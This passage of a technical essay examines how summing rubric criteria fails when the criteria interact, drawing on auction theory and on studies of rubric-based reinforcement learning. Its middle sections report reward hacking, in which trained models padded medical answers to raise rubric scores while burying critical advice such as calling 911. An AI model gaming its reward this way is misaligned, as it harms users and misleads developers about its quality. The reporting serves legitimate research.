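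| Curvature | Fixed weights | Greedy algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 64% | 91% |
| 0.5 | 25% | 79% |
| 0.8 | 4% | 69% |
| 1 | 0% | 63% |

Sviridenko, Vondrák and Ward (2013), in *Optimal approximation for submodular and supermodular optimization with bounded curvature*, raised the second guarantee to 1 − c/e with a more complicated algorithm. At c = 1 the guarantee is still 63%.

An additive model that weights each item by its value alone fails by choosing duplicates. Weighting items by their average marginal value can cause the opposite error, where the model leaves out the most valuable item because there are so many copies of it. Suppose five interchangeable copies of something worth 10 are available, along with several unrelated items worth 1 each. A copy adds 10 only when none of the other four is present, which is true in 1 of the 16 combinations of those four, so its weight is 10/16,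 or about 0.63. A system that chooses three items therefore takes three unrelated ones, worth 3 in total, when one copy and two unrelated items would be worth 12.

### When interactions are small

Curvature concerns ratios. Another approach is to limit the absolute size of the interactions. Feige, Feldman and Talgam-Cohen (2016), in *Approximate Modularity Revisited*, call a valuation ε-modular if, for every two combinations S and T,

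v(S) + v(T) and v(S or T) + v(S and T)

differ by at most ε. Here "S or T" contains the items in either combination and "S and T" contains the items in both. When S and T each add one item to the same starting set, the difference is the size of the interaction I from the four-version test.

Feige and colleagues prove that every ε-modular valuation has an additive model whose error is below 12.65ε on every combination, however many items there are. Kalton and Roberts had proved a constant bound of 44.5ε in 1983. Chierichetti and colleagues, unaware of this result, proved a weaker bound in 2015 that grew with the logarithm of the number of items. The exact constant is still uncertain, but Feige and colleagues show that it is at least 1. *Approximate modularity* (2020) raises the lower limit to 3 for a related constant, whose definition compares only combinations with no items in common.

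A bound on the prediction error also limits the loss from a bad choice. If the model's predictions are never off by more than Δ, it overrates the combination the system chooses by at most Δ and underrates the best one by at most Δ. The system therefore loses at most 2Δ, or about 25ε for an ε-modular valuation.

However, a developer cannot find ε by testing only pairs of criteria, because the condition also covers large combinations. Suppose a rubric has 20 criteria and every pair interacts by only 0.1 points. If S contains ten of the criteria and T the other ten, 100 pairs have one criterion in each set, so ε is at least 100 × 0.1 = 10. In the trip example, ε is 11, as much as the best trip is worth, so the bound is not useful there.

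Even when a good additive model exists, someone has to find it. Asking about single items is risky, because small errors in the weights can all point the same way and add up. Feige and colleagues compare large combinations instead. With four items, their method estimates the first weight as

[v(1234) − v(nothing) + v(12) − v(34) + v(13) − v(24) + v(14) − v(23)] / 4

where v(12) is the value of items 1 and 2 together. If v is additive, everything except the first item's value cancels. The same eight values also give the other three weights, with different signs. For n items, the method uses a number of values proportional to n, and its error is at most proportional to Δ√n. Chierichetti and colleagues showed that no method can do much better unless the number of values it asks for grows faster than any power of n.

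No similar result holds for submodular models, which assume diminishing returns. *On Additive Approximate Submodularity* (2020) constructs valuations that violate the submodular condition by at most a fixed amount, but whose distance from every submodular function grows with the square root of the number of items. A developer who finds only small violations therefore cannot assume that a submodular model will fit.

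### Why strong complements have no such bound

Sviridenko and colleagues extend curvature to all valuations in which an extra item never lowers the value. They define c as 1 minus the smallest ratio between any two marginal values of the same item. The greedy algorithm gets at least a fraction 1 − c of the best value, and no method that evaluates a reasonable number of combinations can guarantee more. The argument for fixed weights also applies to these valuations and again gives (1 − c)².

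Strong complements shrink these guarantees to almost nothing. The right shoe adds 1 without the left shoe and 59 with it, so c is about 0.98. The greedy guarantee is 1.7%, and the guarantee for fixed weights is 0.03%. In the trip example, a hotel adds 0 alone and 11 with flight A, so c = 1 and there is no guarantee.

Bai and Bilmes (2018), in *Greed is Still Good*, study valuations that are the sum of a submodular part and a part with only complements. They define a separate curvature for the complements, based on an item's value alone divided by its marginal value when everything else is present. If an item is worth nothing alone but something with the rest, this curvature is 1, and the fraction of the best value they can guarantee falls to zero. They also prove, under the standard assumption that P ≠ NP, that no efficient algorithm can guarantee a fixed positive fraction of the best value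 for all such valuations. When items are worthless alone, their individual values don't show which combinations are valuable, and there are too many combinations to try them all.

Fixed weights can fail badly even when the items are all complements and none are substitutes, as a small change to the trip example shows. Suppose a combination is worth the number of flight-and-hotel pairs it contains, so two flights and three hotels are worth 6. A flight's average marginal value is 1.5, because a random combination contains 1.5 hotels on average, and a hotel's is 1. A system choosing two items again takes both flights and gets 0, although a flight and a hotel would be worth 1. Yet the additive model explains 83% of the variance, more than in the original example.

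A poor fit does not always lead to a bad choice. Suppose ten parts are worth 100 together and nothing if any is missing. The additive model explains 1% of the variance, but it gives each part a positive weight of 100/512, or just under 0.2. If a system can take ten items and is offered only these, it takes them all and gets 100. If it is also offered ten independent items worth 0.2 each, it takes those instead and gets 2.

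### More flexible models

So far each item has been either present or absent. Hotel guests and peer reviewers instead grade each criterion on a scale, and researchers often try to rescue the weighted sum by transforming the grades. Kitch and Shah study how far this can go. They assume only that a higher grade on one criterion never lowers the overall score, and they compare three kinds of model:

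- A linear model is a weighted sum of the grades.
- A generalized additive model first transforms each grade separately, so that going from 1 to 2 can count for more than going from 3 to 4. It then adds the results and may transform the total.
- A generalized additive model with interactions also includes products of the transformed grades, for any group of criteria, before it transforms the total.

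Each kind provably fails on some reasonable patterns of judgment. For the second kind, two criteria with three grades each are enough to show this. Suppose the overall scores are as follows.

| | Second criterion: 1 | Second criterion: 2 | Second criterion: 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First criterion: 1 | 1 | 2 | 6 |
| First criterion: 2 | 3 | 5 | 7 |
| First criterion: 3 | 4 | 8 | 9 |

In the middle column, raising the first criterion from 1 to 2 moves the score from 2 to 5. In the left column, raising it from 2 to 3 moves the score from 3 to 4, which is within that range. In an additive model, the step from 1 to 2 must therefore be larger than the step from 2 to 3. But in the middle column, the step from 2 to 3 moves the score from 5 to 8, while in the right column, the step from 1 to 2 moves it from 6 to 7, which is within that range. So the step from 2 to 3 must be larger, which is a contradiction.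 Transforming the total cannot remove the contradiction because it keeps all the scores in the same order.

Product terms let the effect of a step in the first criterion depend on the second. But with two criteria, the second can only multiply all the steps of the first by the same factor. If it doubles the effect of going from 1 to 2, it must also double the effect of going from 2 to 3. Kitch and Shah construct a table with four grades per criterion in which the order of the scores requires the factor to differ between steps. So adding interaction terms doesn't guarantee a good fit, even if the model includes every possible product.

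Kitch and Shah repeat these small tables across larger scales to get general results. Proposition 4.1 states that for some patterns of judgment, even the best model with interactions has an average squared error above a fixed constant, however many criteria or grades there are. Proposition 4.2 states that for some patterns, every generalized additive model puts at least a fixed share of all pairs in the wrong order. They describe these errors as comparable to those of random guessing, up to a constant factor.

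The propositions do not specify the constant, which matters a great deal here. The proof of the first gives 1/18,432 on a scale from 0 to 1, which corresponds to a typical error of less than 1% of the scale. The proof of the second implies that the model gets at least about one pair in 81 wrong, while random guessing gets half wrong. The true worst cases may well be worse, but the proofs do not show this. The proofs also concern patterns chosen to be difficult, and do not establish how often people judge in such ways.

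Neither proposition covers rubrics with yes-or-no criteria, since the first requires at least four grades and the second at least three. For these rubrics, a model with a term for every product of criteria can fit any valuation exactly. An additive model can still fail, even if its total is transformed. Suppose a traveller can go to Rome or Oslo, and each city has its own flight and hotel. The two useful pairs contain the same four items as the two mismatched pairs, so both sets of pairs have the same total weight. At least one mismatched pair must therefore score at least as high as one of the useful pairs.

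### Results on hotel ratings and peer reviews

As a remedy, Kitch and Shah propose an algorithm that can fit any pattern in which higher grades never hurt. It adds a penalty for departing from the nearest linear model and sets its size by testing on held-out data. The model is fully flexible with no penalty and linear with an infinite one.

When people's judgments really are linear, the algorithm provably does almost as well as linear regression. When they are not, its error still shrinks towards zero as data accumulate, but the guaranteed rate is slow when there are many criteria. With N ratings and d criteria, the bound on the error falls roughly as N^(−1/d), so halving the bound takes about 64 times as much data with six criteria and about a million times as much with 20.

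In simulations with two criteria, Kitch and Shah made the overall score depend on the lower of the two weighted grades, a case of perfect complements. With 50 ratings, linear regression had about 1.2 times the error of their algorithm. With 1,000 ratings, it had more than 13 times the error, because the regression's error had stopped falling at around 400 ratings.

The differences were smaller on real ratings. Kitch and Shah used Tripadvisor reviews in which guests rated a hotel overall and graded its value, rooms, location, cleanliness, service and sleep quality. Guests who gave the same six grades often gave different overall ratings, and no function of the grades can predict that variation, so Kitch and Shah subtracted the lowest error that any non-decreasing function could achieve on the test data and called the rest reducible error.

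| Reviews from 2019 | Linear regression | Kitch and Shah's algorithm | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction error | 0.245 | 0.217 | 12% |
| Reducible error | 0.041 | 0.013 | 69% |

For business, couples and family trips, reducible error fell by 54% to 61%, but prediction error fell by only about 8% because most of linear regression's error was noise. In the 2019 reviews, the typical error fell from about 0.49 stars to 0.47. Kitch and Shah conclude that linear regression may be good enough for predicting ratings, but that a flexible model is worth having for finding out what people value. A reward model is closer to the second case, because training does not average out its mistakes.

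These results do not show how much of the improvement came from interactions. When the other grades were fixed at three stars, a better grade for service, location or value helped a lot at the bottom of the scale and hardly at all between four and five stars. A generalized additive model can represent diminishing returns within a single criterion, but Kitch and Shah did not test one on these data.

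The reviews for ICLR 2026, a large machine learning conference, give better evidence of interactions. Kitch and Shah analysed 75,859 reviews, which grade each paper's soundness, presentation and contribution from 1 to 4 and give an overall rating from 0 to 10. One extra point on a criterion raised the overall rating by about 0.4 when the other grades were 1 or 2, and by about 1.2 when they were 3 or 4, so the criteria behaved as complements. On held-out data, the algorithm did best with no penalty, and the fully linear model did worst. In reviews from 2023 to 2025, the algorithm also had lower reducible error than linear regression, but the differences were not statistically significant.

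As with the recipe ratings, this result depends on treating the scale as evenly spaced. But anyone who averages the ratings to decide which papers to accept already treats the steps as equal, so the interaction is real for that purpose.

Kitch and Shah also estimated how much it matters that reviewers combine the same grades differently. They replaced each overall rating with the one their model predicted from that reviewer's own grades, and then accepted the papers with the highest averages. About 16% of decisions changed. But many papers are close to the acceptance threshold, and about 30% of decisions would change if one randomly chosen reviewer per paper raised or lowered their rating by one level.

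Language models that review papers combine grades in their own ways. On reviews of the same ICLR 2024 papers, GPT-4o was much more consistent than human reviewers, with an irreducible error of 0.32 compared with 1.25 for the humans, while Llama 3.1 70B was about as inconsistent as the humans. The average squared difference from the human pattern was 0.97 for GPT-4o and 5.16 for Llama. Both models are now old, but the same comparison would be useful for any model used as a judge, because a judge could agree with people on every criterion and still combine the criteria differently.

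## Training a language model on a sum of criteria

A system that chooses from a fixed list cannot do worse than the worst option on it. Reinforcement learning also creates new options, because it keeps changing the model until its responses score well. If the reward adds up criteria that depend on each other, training can produce responses that get most of the points but lack the part that makes the rest useful.

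### How easy criteria make up for decisive ones

*Rubrics as Rewards* defines explicit aggregation as the weighted sum of separately judged criteria, divided by their total weight. In its experiments, an essential criterion had a weight of 1.0, an important one 0.7 and an optional one 0.3. An answer could therefore fully compensate for missing an essential criterion by meeting one important criterion and one optional one.

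Training encourages compensation because some criteria are much easier to meet than others. Let pᵢ be the probability that the model's response meets criterion i, and let W be the total weight. The expected reward is

(w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + … + wₘpₘ) / W

Raising pᵢ by 0.1 adds 0.1wᵢ/W, whatever else the response contains. Deciding correctly whether a patient needs emergency care may take clinical reasoning that a small model lacks, while a reminder to drink water takes almost none. If both criteria have the same weight, the model can earn the same credit far more easily by including the reminder.

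This incentive is visible before any training. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* edited an untrained model's answers to 300 clinical cases and measured how a weighted-sum reward changed. Naming a concrete item without analysing it raised the reward by 7.3 points out of 100. Deleting the most important recommendation lowered it by 0.9 points, less than the 1.1-point change from a harmless paraphrase. An answer that drops its key advice and mentions one more item therefore scores higher than the original.

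### What happened on medical questions

The same researchers then trained Qwen3-4B, a small open-weight language model, on medical questions with this kind of reward. The model wrote eight responses to each question, a judge scored them, and the GRPO algorithm made responses that scored above the group's average more probable. Training ran for 300 steps, with no penalty for diverging from the original model. The researchers repeated it with three random seeds.

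A different judge from the one that supplied the training rewards scored the trained model's responses in two ways. Rubric coverage is the score on detailed criteria written for each question, similar to those used in training. Appropriateness is the score on separate criteria written by physicians and never used in training. These criteria assess whether the response gets the decision right for the particular user, for example whether it states an emergency referral clearly or buries it in other text.

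Coverage rose from 26.6 to 32.1, while appropriateness fell from 54.1 to 26.0. Most of the drop came early; in a repeat of the experiment, appropriateness fell from 55.8 to 35.9 within the first 50 steps. It also fell for the larger Qwen3-8B, from 62.5 to 29.5. A developer who looked only at coverage, the score that published work usually reports, would have concluded that training had worked.

After training, the model's answers were about four times as long. When a user wrote "My baby has a fever", it replied with 10,900 characters and failed both of the physicians' criteria for that case. In another answer, the advice to call 911 first appeared after more than 2,000 characters.

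All these scores come from language models, so the fall could in principle come from the judge rather than the answers. To check this, two judges from different model families compared the trained and untrained models' answers without a rubric. With ties and inconsistent verdicts excluded, one chose the untrained model's answer in 66% of pairs and the other in 94%. The main judge also agreed with individual physicians almost as well as physicians agreed with each other (0.62 against 0.65 on a standard measure), although it did worse on complex responses. The fall seems well established, but its size depends on the judge. A judge from the same family as the training judge found a fall of only about 8 points.

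### Making criteria count together

ProRubric, the paper's proposed method, uses a language model to sort each question's criteria into two to five groups once, before training. In an emergency case, the groups might cover ruling out dangerous causes, choosing tests and deciding where the patient should go. A response earns the combined weight of a group's criteria if it meets all of them, and otherwise earns nothing for that group. This rule is a logical AND, which bidders in combinatorial auctions also use to express complements.

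Grouping changes what each criterion is worth to the model. Suppose a group has g criteria with a combined weight of w, and the response meets each criterion independently. The group's expected contribution to the reward is

(w/W) × p₁ × p₂ × … × p_g

Differentiating with respect to p₁ shows how much the reward gains when the first criterion becomes more likely:

(w/W) × p₂ × … × p_g

When a group of criteria counts only if all of them hold, the value of meeting one criterion is proportional to the chance that the others hold. Take five criteria of weight 1 in a rubric with a total weight of 20. Under a weighted sum, each is always worth 1/20, or 0.05. If they form a group and the other four each hold independently with probability 0.9, the fifth is worth 0.25 × 0.9⁴, or about 0.16. If the other four each hold with probability 0.5, it is worth about 0.016. The model therefore gains most by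 completing a nearly complete group, and very little by meeting scattered criteria. In practice, a response that meets one criterion in a group is more likely to meet the others, but the incentive has the same direction.

ProRubric also rewrites each group as a short description and adds a failure clause. The clause names something, such as delaying urgent care, that makes the group fail no matter what else the response contains. Without such a clause, the rubric might not penalise a needless high-risk test. In the editing experiment, adding such a test to a response raised the weighted sum by 0.3 points but lowered ProRubric's reward by 5.8.

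The researchers trained versions of Qwen3-4B that differed only in the reward or the response limit.

| Training reward | Appropriateness | Coverage | Length in characters |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (untrained model) | 54.1 | 26.6 | 3,000 |
| Weighted sum | 26.0 | 32.1 | 11,700 |
| Weighted sum, shorter answers | 27.1 | 30.4 | 6,800 |
| Weighted sum, new weights | 25.3 | 32.0 | 12,400 |
| Same criteria in groups | 34.9 | 33.8 | 10,400 |
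| Same criteria, one overall score | 36.7 | 34.9 | 10,700 |
| ProRubric | 36.8 | 35.0 | 9,800 |

Shortening the answers by 42% barely helped, so length alone does not explain the fall. The researchers also tripled the weight of critical criteria and gave no weight to formatting and duplicates, but appropriateness did not change. A higher weight makes the decisive criterion worth more, but the other criteria still count just as much when it is missing.

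Grouping the criteria without changing their wording recovered about a third of the loss. Asking the judge to read the whole rubric and give one overall score did slightly better. *Rubrics as Rewards* calls this implicit aggregation, and it also produced that paper's best overall results. The method needs no groups or weights, so it is the easiest fix to try, but the developer can no longer see how much each criterion contributed.

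A penalty for moving away from the starting model also helps, but with a weighted sum it works mainly by preventing the model from learning. A strong penalty (β = 0.04) kept appropriateness at 49.3 but raised coverage only 1.8 points above the untrained model's. With a weaker penalty (β = 0.01), ProRubric reached an appropriateness of 48.0 and a coverage of 30.5, compared with 27.9 and 27.7 for the weighted sum.

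The researchers also trained the model simply to imitate example responses, each the best of six by rubric score, and the result complicates the case for reinforcement learning here. Appropriateness rose to 66.3, well above the untrained model, and coverage was about as high as with ProRubric. So choosing the best of six responses by rubric score did no visible harm, whereas hundreds of steps of optimisation against the score did. After imitation training, however, the 4B model scored 5.7 points lower on a medical exam, and the 8B model scored 12 points lower on a test of graduate-level science.

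### Other subjects and the remaining gap

The researchers repeated the experiment in three other subjects. To compare subjects, they scored appropriateness on four general criteria, such as whether the response deals with the main request first and leaves out unhelpful material. The table shows the change from the untrained model.

| Subject | Weighted sum | ProRubric |
|---|---|---|
| Medicine | −28.9 | −15.6 |
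| Science | −11.2 | −3.7 |
| Dialogue | −7.1 | −0.3 |
| Writing | +16.0 | +24.3 |

Writing improved even with a weighted sum, for reasons that remain unclear. So additive rewards don't always make answers worse, and the effect depends on what the criteria require. A response could meet many criteria in the medical rubrics just by mentioning something. The science rubrics required things like deriving a threshold energy from a physical invariant, and 195 of 300 edits that merely named an item left the reward unchanged. But adding correct, relevant material that no criterion required raised the reward in all four subjects, by 11 points in science and 23 in medicine. Training can therefore push a model towards long answers even when it can't gain points just by naming things.

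In science, changing only the aggregation helped much less. Grouping the original criteria or giving one overall score recovered at most 3.2 points, compared with 7.5 for ProRubric's rewritten groups. The paper suggests that a long list of substantive criteria overburdens the judge. It is unclear whether the longer science answers were worse overall, because in comparisons without a rubric, one judge almost always preferred the trained model and the other usually preferred the untrained one. On ResearchQA, a benchmark that rewards broad answers to research questions, the weighted sum beat ProRubric by 1.8 points.

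In medicine, ProRubric still left appropriateness 17 points below the untrained model. The paper's explanation is that the group scores are added, so a response can still make up for a failed group with the others. Its own results give this only limited support. When the researchers tried one big group, which leaves nothing to add, appropriateness was 36.9, almost the same as before, and answers still averaged 9,600 characters. Compensation between groups may explain part of the gap, but something else must be encouraging long answers.

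### Rubrics that leave out what to avoid

Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) had found a similar reversal a few months earlier in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, and attributed it to what rubrics leave out. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on medical questions with a fairly accurate judge, then asked three frontier models to compare its answers with those of the original model. The frontier models preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts when given the rubric, but preferred the original on 78.4% without it. On scales from 1 to 7, the trained model gained 1.1 points for completeness but lost 0.9 for factual correctness, 1.1 for relevance and 2.9 for conciseness.

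Mahmoud and colleagues classified almost 13,000 rubric criteria and found that 90.2% of the weight rewarded a response for containing something. Only 8.6% depended on whether claims were true or whether the response avoided something undesirable. This is understandable, because an expert can list the facts a good answer needs but cannot list every way an answer might mislead. During training, the share of criteria for containing something that the model met rose from 27.6% to 42.5%, while the share of the other criteria that it met fell slightly, from 51.6% to 49.6%.

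This evidence is correlational, as Mahmoud and colleagues acknowledge. The experiments with ProRubric provide stronger evidence that aggregation matters, because they kept the wording of the criteria fixed. But one of those experiments also supports the rival explanation. The researchers added a single criterion to every rubric, which required the response to answer the question, stay in scope and suit the person asking. It made up between a sixth and a third of the total weight in the weighted sum. Appropriateness rose from 26.0 to 34.2, nearly as much as it did when the researchers grouped the original criteria.

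The test for interactions between features can also be applied to repairs. Appropriateness was 26.0 with neither repair, 34.2 with the extra criterion, 36.8 with ProRubric and 43.1 with both. The interaction is therefore I = 43.1 − 36.8 − 34.2 + 26.0 = −1.9, which is within the variation between seeds. The two repairs seem to fix largely separate problems, so a developer probably needs both. The extra criterion has an unfair advantage because it rewards nearly the same thing the physicians' test measures, which is why the researchers left it out of ProRubric.

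### Changing each score before adding

Several other repairs keep the sum but change what goes into it. Maura-Rivero, Nagpal and colleagues (2025), in *Utility-inspired Reward Transformations Improve Reinforcement Learning Training of Language Models*, borrow an idea from economics, where an extra loaf of bread is worth a great deal to a starving person and little to someone with a full pantry. They pass a score r through a function that is steep below a threshold τ and flattens out above it. With the settings that worked best, the function is

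ln(r − τ + 1) if r is above τ

2(r − τ) if r is at or below τ

with τ = 0. Suppose one response scores 4 for helpfulness and −2 for harmlessness, and another scores 1 for both. The plain sum is 2 in each case. If we transform only the harmlessness score, as Maura-Rivero and colleagues did in their experiment, the first response gets 4 − 4 = 0 and the second gets 1 + ln 2, or about 1.7.

They trained a model with two billion parameters on each version of the reward. Leaving out ties, a judge model rated responses from the model trained on the transformed reward more harmless 75% of the time and more helpful 52% of the time than responses from the model trained on the untransformed reward. Most of the benefit came from the steeper penalty. In the 2026 version of the paper, removing that penalty made the model much less helpful because the model began to avoid answering, while removing the flattening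 made little difference.

The transformation makes compensation harder but doesn't rule it out. In the example, a high enough helpfulness score can still outweigh any harm. If we transformed both scores, helpfulness would have to reach about 54 to cancel a harmlessness score of −2. The method also needs a meaningful threshold, which is hard to choose for reward models trained on comparisons because their scores have no natural zero.

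More importantly, this kind of transformation adds no interaction between scores, so extra helpfulness is worth the same whether the response is safe or dangerous. A yes-or-no criterion has only two possible scores, so transforming them only changes the criterion's weight and adds a constant, and new weights did not help in the medical experiment.

Even when criteria don't interact, a sum can misrank responses if the judge's scores differ more between met and unmet for some criteria than for others. Some judges give each criterion a continuous score, based on how much more probable "yes" is than "no" under the judge model. *How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking* defines a criterion's gain as its average score when a response meets it minus its average score when a response doesn't. The criterion's real influence on the reward is its weight times its gain. Suppose three criteria have equal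 weights but gains of 30, 10 and 10, because the judge is much more confident about the first. A response that meets only the first then beats one that meets only the other two, by 30 to 20.

Rescaling the scores so that every gain is equal, the obvious remedy, made the reward's rankings less accurate when the researchers tried it with a small judge. They used the correct labels to calculate the gains, and the share of groups of responses that the reward ranked entirely correctly fell from 75.3% to 70.3%. Rescaling divides each score by the criterion's gain, so it magnifies the noise in the criteria that are hard for the judge to assess.

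Limiting extreme scores worked better. For each group of responses, the researchers split all the scores into a low cluster and a high cluster and found the median of each. They raised scores below the lower median to that median, and lowered scores above the higher median to that one. This limits the influence of any single criterion, and the share of correctly ranked groups rose to 77.2%. Training with the limited scores raised a model's score on a writing benchmark from 43.3 to 52.2, compared with 45.8 without the limits.

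The ranking tests count a response as better whenever it meets more criteria, so they presuppose additivity. Clipping brings a weighted sum closer to the one its designer intended, but the intended sum is still wrong if meeting one criterion is worthless without meeting another.

### Letting one criterion depend on another

Lv, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating False Credit Propagation*, build the interactions between criteria into the reward. They use "false credit propagation" for cases where a criterion adds or subtracts points even though the condition that makes it relevant is missing. For example, a response may get credit for using evidence when its facts are wrong, or lose points for omitting a medical caveat when it gave no medical advice.

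The GEAR method represents a rubric as a graph in which arrows run from conditions to the criteria that depend on them. A language model draws the graph once per question, before training. Each arrow has a retention factor λ, the share of its score that the dependent criterion keeps if the condition fails. The factor is 0.6 for a weak prerequisite, 0.2 for a strong one and 0 for a condition that decides whether the criterion applies.

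The judge's score for criterion i is treated as a probability pᵢ. If condition j holds, which has probability qⱼ, criterion i keeps its full score. Otherwise it keeps a share λ. On average it therefore keeps qⱼ + (1 − qⱼ)λ. GEAR multiplies these factors over all the conditions of i, as if they were independent:

qᵢ = pᵢ × (product over conditions j of [qⱼ + (1 − qⱼ)λⱼᵢ])

It works through the graph in order, starting with criteria that have no conditions, for which q = p. The reward is then the usual weighted sum, with q in place of p.

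Suppose a criterion asks for evidence supporting a recommended dose, and the judge gives it 0.9. Its strong prerequisite, that the dose is right, gets only 0.3. The adjusted score for evidence is 0.9 × (0.3 + 0.7 × 0.2), or about 0.40. The graph also makes the decisive criterion, the right dose, count for more. If three criteria like the one for evidence depend on the dose and all have weight 1, raising the probability that the dose is right increases the total score by 1 + 3 × 0.9 × 0.8 = 3.16 times as much as under a plain sum. Here the extra increase comes from the dependencies, so a response with the wrong dose does not receive it.

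Lv and colleagues trained two models, with seven and eight billion parameters, and tested them on medical, writing and legal benchmarks. They compared GEAR with the plain sum and with hard gating, which uses the same graph but cancels a criterion completely when its condition fails.

| Average benchmark score | Plain sum | Hard gating | GEAR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 66.4 | 64.0 | 72.6 |
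| Llama-3.1-8B | 66.6 | 64.1 | 73.9 |

The gains depend on drawing the right arrows. On the medical benchmark, the first model scored 62.9 with GEAR, 56.7 with the plain sum, and 55.8 with a graph that had the same number of arrows in random places. Human annotators judged 92% of a sample of arrows valid, but they did not check how many dependencies the graphs had missed.

A simpler method achieved about half of GEAR's improvement. Lv and colleagues wrote each condition into the text of the criterion that depended on it, then added the scores as usual. The average over both models rose from 66.5 to 70.2, compared with 73.3 for GEAR. This method applies the philosophers' defence of additivity, which is to describe the parts differently when they interact. A developer who cannot change the training code can still use it.

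GEAR handles only one kind of interaction, in which a failed condition can reduce the effect of another criterion. Its graph can therefore represent many complements but not substitutes, such as two treatments when either would do, or two criteria that reward nearly the same thing. The benchmarks also score responses against rubrics, so these results are closer to measuring coverage than appropriateness. In a blind comparison of 250 pairs of responses, annotators preferred GEAR to the plain sum in 73% of the cases where they had a preference, but they were judging how well the responses fitted the rubric.

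### Gates on essential criteria

A gate is a simpler way to stop compensation, because it needs only a list of essential criteria instead of a graph. Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards*, use one for questions about images. Each criterion gets a score from 0 to 1. The reward is the weighted sum, unless

- any essential criterion scores below 0.5, or
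- two or more essential criteria score at least 0.5 but less than 1.

In either case the reward is 0. The second rule lets a response get away with one partly met essential criterion, but not two.

Yu and colleagues also tried to make the scores reliable. Wherever possible, a language model only extracts a value from the response, such as a time or a position in the image, and a program compares it with the correct one. The language model isn't given the correct value, so it can't copy that value. Special training raised its accuracy on individual criteria from 71.7% to 95.0%. Averaged over 15 benchmarks, models trained on these scores did 0.8 to 1.7 points better than models trained only on whether the final answer was correct. The two training methods differ in their criteria, checks and aggregation, so the comparison doesn't show how much the gate contributed.

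*RUBAS* (2026), a method for training AI agents to act safely, limits the effect of a failed gate. It divides the rubric into dimensions, and violating a strict criterion brings a penalty score for that dimension only. The reward is a weighted average of the dimension scores, so a response with a violation can still earn points on the other dimensions. This gives the model something to learn from, but it also lets those points partly make up for the violation.

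### Why strict rules help in one study and hurt in another

In the medical experiment, requiring every criterion in a group to be met improved appropriateness by 9 points, while hard gating lowered Lv and colleagues' benchmark scores by more than 2 points. The studies used different models, judges and tests, so any explanation for the opposite results is partly a guess, but three differences probably matter.

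A strict rule, which requires a response to pass every criterion in a group, becomes unreliable when it combines many separate verdicts from a noisy judge. Suppose a response meets all four criteria in a group, and the judge gets each one right 90% of the time, independently. A program that requires four separate passes wrongly fails the group 34% of the time, because 0.9⁴ is about 0.66. If the judge instead gives one verdict on all four criteria together, with the same accuracy, that falls to 10%.

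The medical experiment used one verdict per group. Hard gating instead applied separate scores to a graph with almost as many arrows as criteria, so one mistaken score could cancel several others. On cases that annotators had labelled, hard gating kept 23% of the credit that responses deserved for dependent criteria, while GEAR kept 65%.

A single verdict on a group of criteria tends to be too lenient. Mahmoud and colleagues examined about 53,000 cases in which a training judge gave credit that all three stronger judges rejected. In 36% of them, the criterion had several parts and the response met only some. A group that formally requires every part to be met may therefore be fairly lenient in practice, which spares good responses but can also give credit to bad ones.

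GRPO learns from differences in reward within a group of responses, so it learns nothing from a group whose responses all get the same reward. Suppose a rubric has 27 criteria and a response meets each one with probability 0.9, independently. It meets all of them only 6% of the time. If the reward requires all 27, there is a 62% chance that every response in a group of eight gets 0. The result was close to this when one experiment put all of each medical rubric's criteria into a single group. About two thirds of the groups of eight responses had identical rewards, and coverage was 1.5 points lower than with several groups of criteria. Splitting the criteria into a few groups keeps more of the differences between responses.

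In the medical results, partial credit worked about as well as strict grading, so they don't show that strictness itself is useful. Appropriateness was 36.3 when the judge gave each ProRubric group 0 to 3 points, and 36.8 when it gave each group a pass or a fail. One overall score from 1 to 10 did equally well. None of these rewards scores criteria separately and adds up the results, and that seems to matter more than whether the rule is strict. GEAR also gives partial credit, and it beat hard gating with the same graph.

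A gate is therefore safest with few criteria and an accurate judge. Yu and colleagues had about three criteria per question, and their judge was 95% accurate on each criterion and got every criterion right for 87% of responses. With 27 criteria and the same accuracy on each, it would get them all right for only 25% of responses if its errors were independent. Before training, a developer can run the judge on responses that experts have already accepted and count how many the gate would reject.

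## Choosing a language for the value of combinations

Gates, graphs of conditions, and groups of criteria that count only as a whole are all notations for how criteria combine. Auction researchers have studied a wider range of such notations, called bidding languages, which let a person state values for combinations without listing them all. Nisan (2000), in *Bidding and Allocation in Combinatorial Auctions*, describes the choice of language as a trade-off between expressiveness and simplicity. The language should express the values people have, and express common ones briefly, but a stated value should also be easy to compute and use.

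At one extreme, bidders could submit a computer program that calculates their values. Nisan points out that this would express every reasonable valuation concisely but leave the auctioneer with no practical way to find a good allocation. A neural reward model has a similar drawback. It can score any response, but a developer cannot directly see which features depend on each other.

No language can describe every valuation briefly. Suppose there are 20 items, any combination of more than ten is worth 1, any combination of fewer than ten is worth 0, and each combination of exactly ten may be worth 0 or 1. There are 184,756 combinations of ten, so in any notation some of these valuations take at least 184,756 bits to write down. Choosing a language therefore means guessing which kinds of valuations people have. *The Communication Complexity of Combinatorial Auctions with Additional Succinct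 Bidders* (2025) calls a class of valuations succinct if a message of polynomial length can identify any member, and adds that whether a class is succinct always depends on the protocol for sending messages.

### OR and XOR bids

The basic unit is the atomic bid, which consists of a set of items and a price. It assigns that price to every combination that contains all of those items, and 0 to all others.

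In an OR bid, the bidder lists atomic bids and will accept any number of them, as long as no item is used twice. In an XOR bid, the bidder will accept only one bid from the list. If a buyer offers 10 for a red shirt and 10 for a blue one, the two shirts together are worth 20 under OR and 10 under XOR.

Nisan shows that OR bids can express exactly the valuations without substitutes. Under OR, two combinations with no items in common are always worth at least as much together as the sum of their separate values, because the best bids for each can be accepted together. XOR bids can express every valuation in which an extra item never lowers the value, because the bidder can list every combination, and often must. An additive valuation of 20 items takes 20 atomic bids under OR but 1,048,575 under XOR, because every combination is worth more than any smaller one inside it and needs its own bid.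 Researchers still use XOR as a standard assumption, for example in *Weakest Bidder Types and New Core-Selecting Combinatorial Auctions* (2025).

XOR bids are easy to evaluate because a combination is worth the highest price among the atomic bids it contains. Evaluating an OR bid requires finding the set of non-overlapping bids with the highest total price, which is NP-complete and as hard as dividing the items among many bidders. Auctioneers can accept this difficulty because they have to solve the division problem anyway. A developer who needs a reward for every response during training doesn't otherwise have to solve it, although the calculation would probably be fast for a rubric with a few dozen atomic bids.

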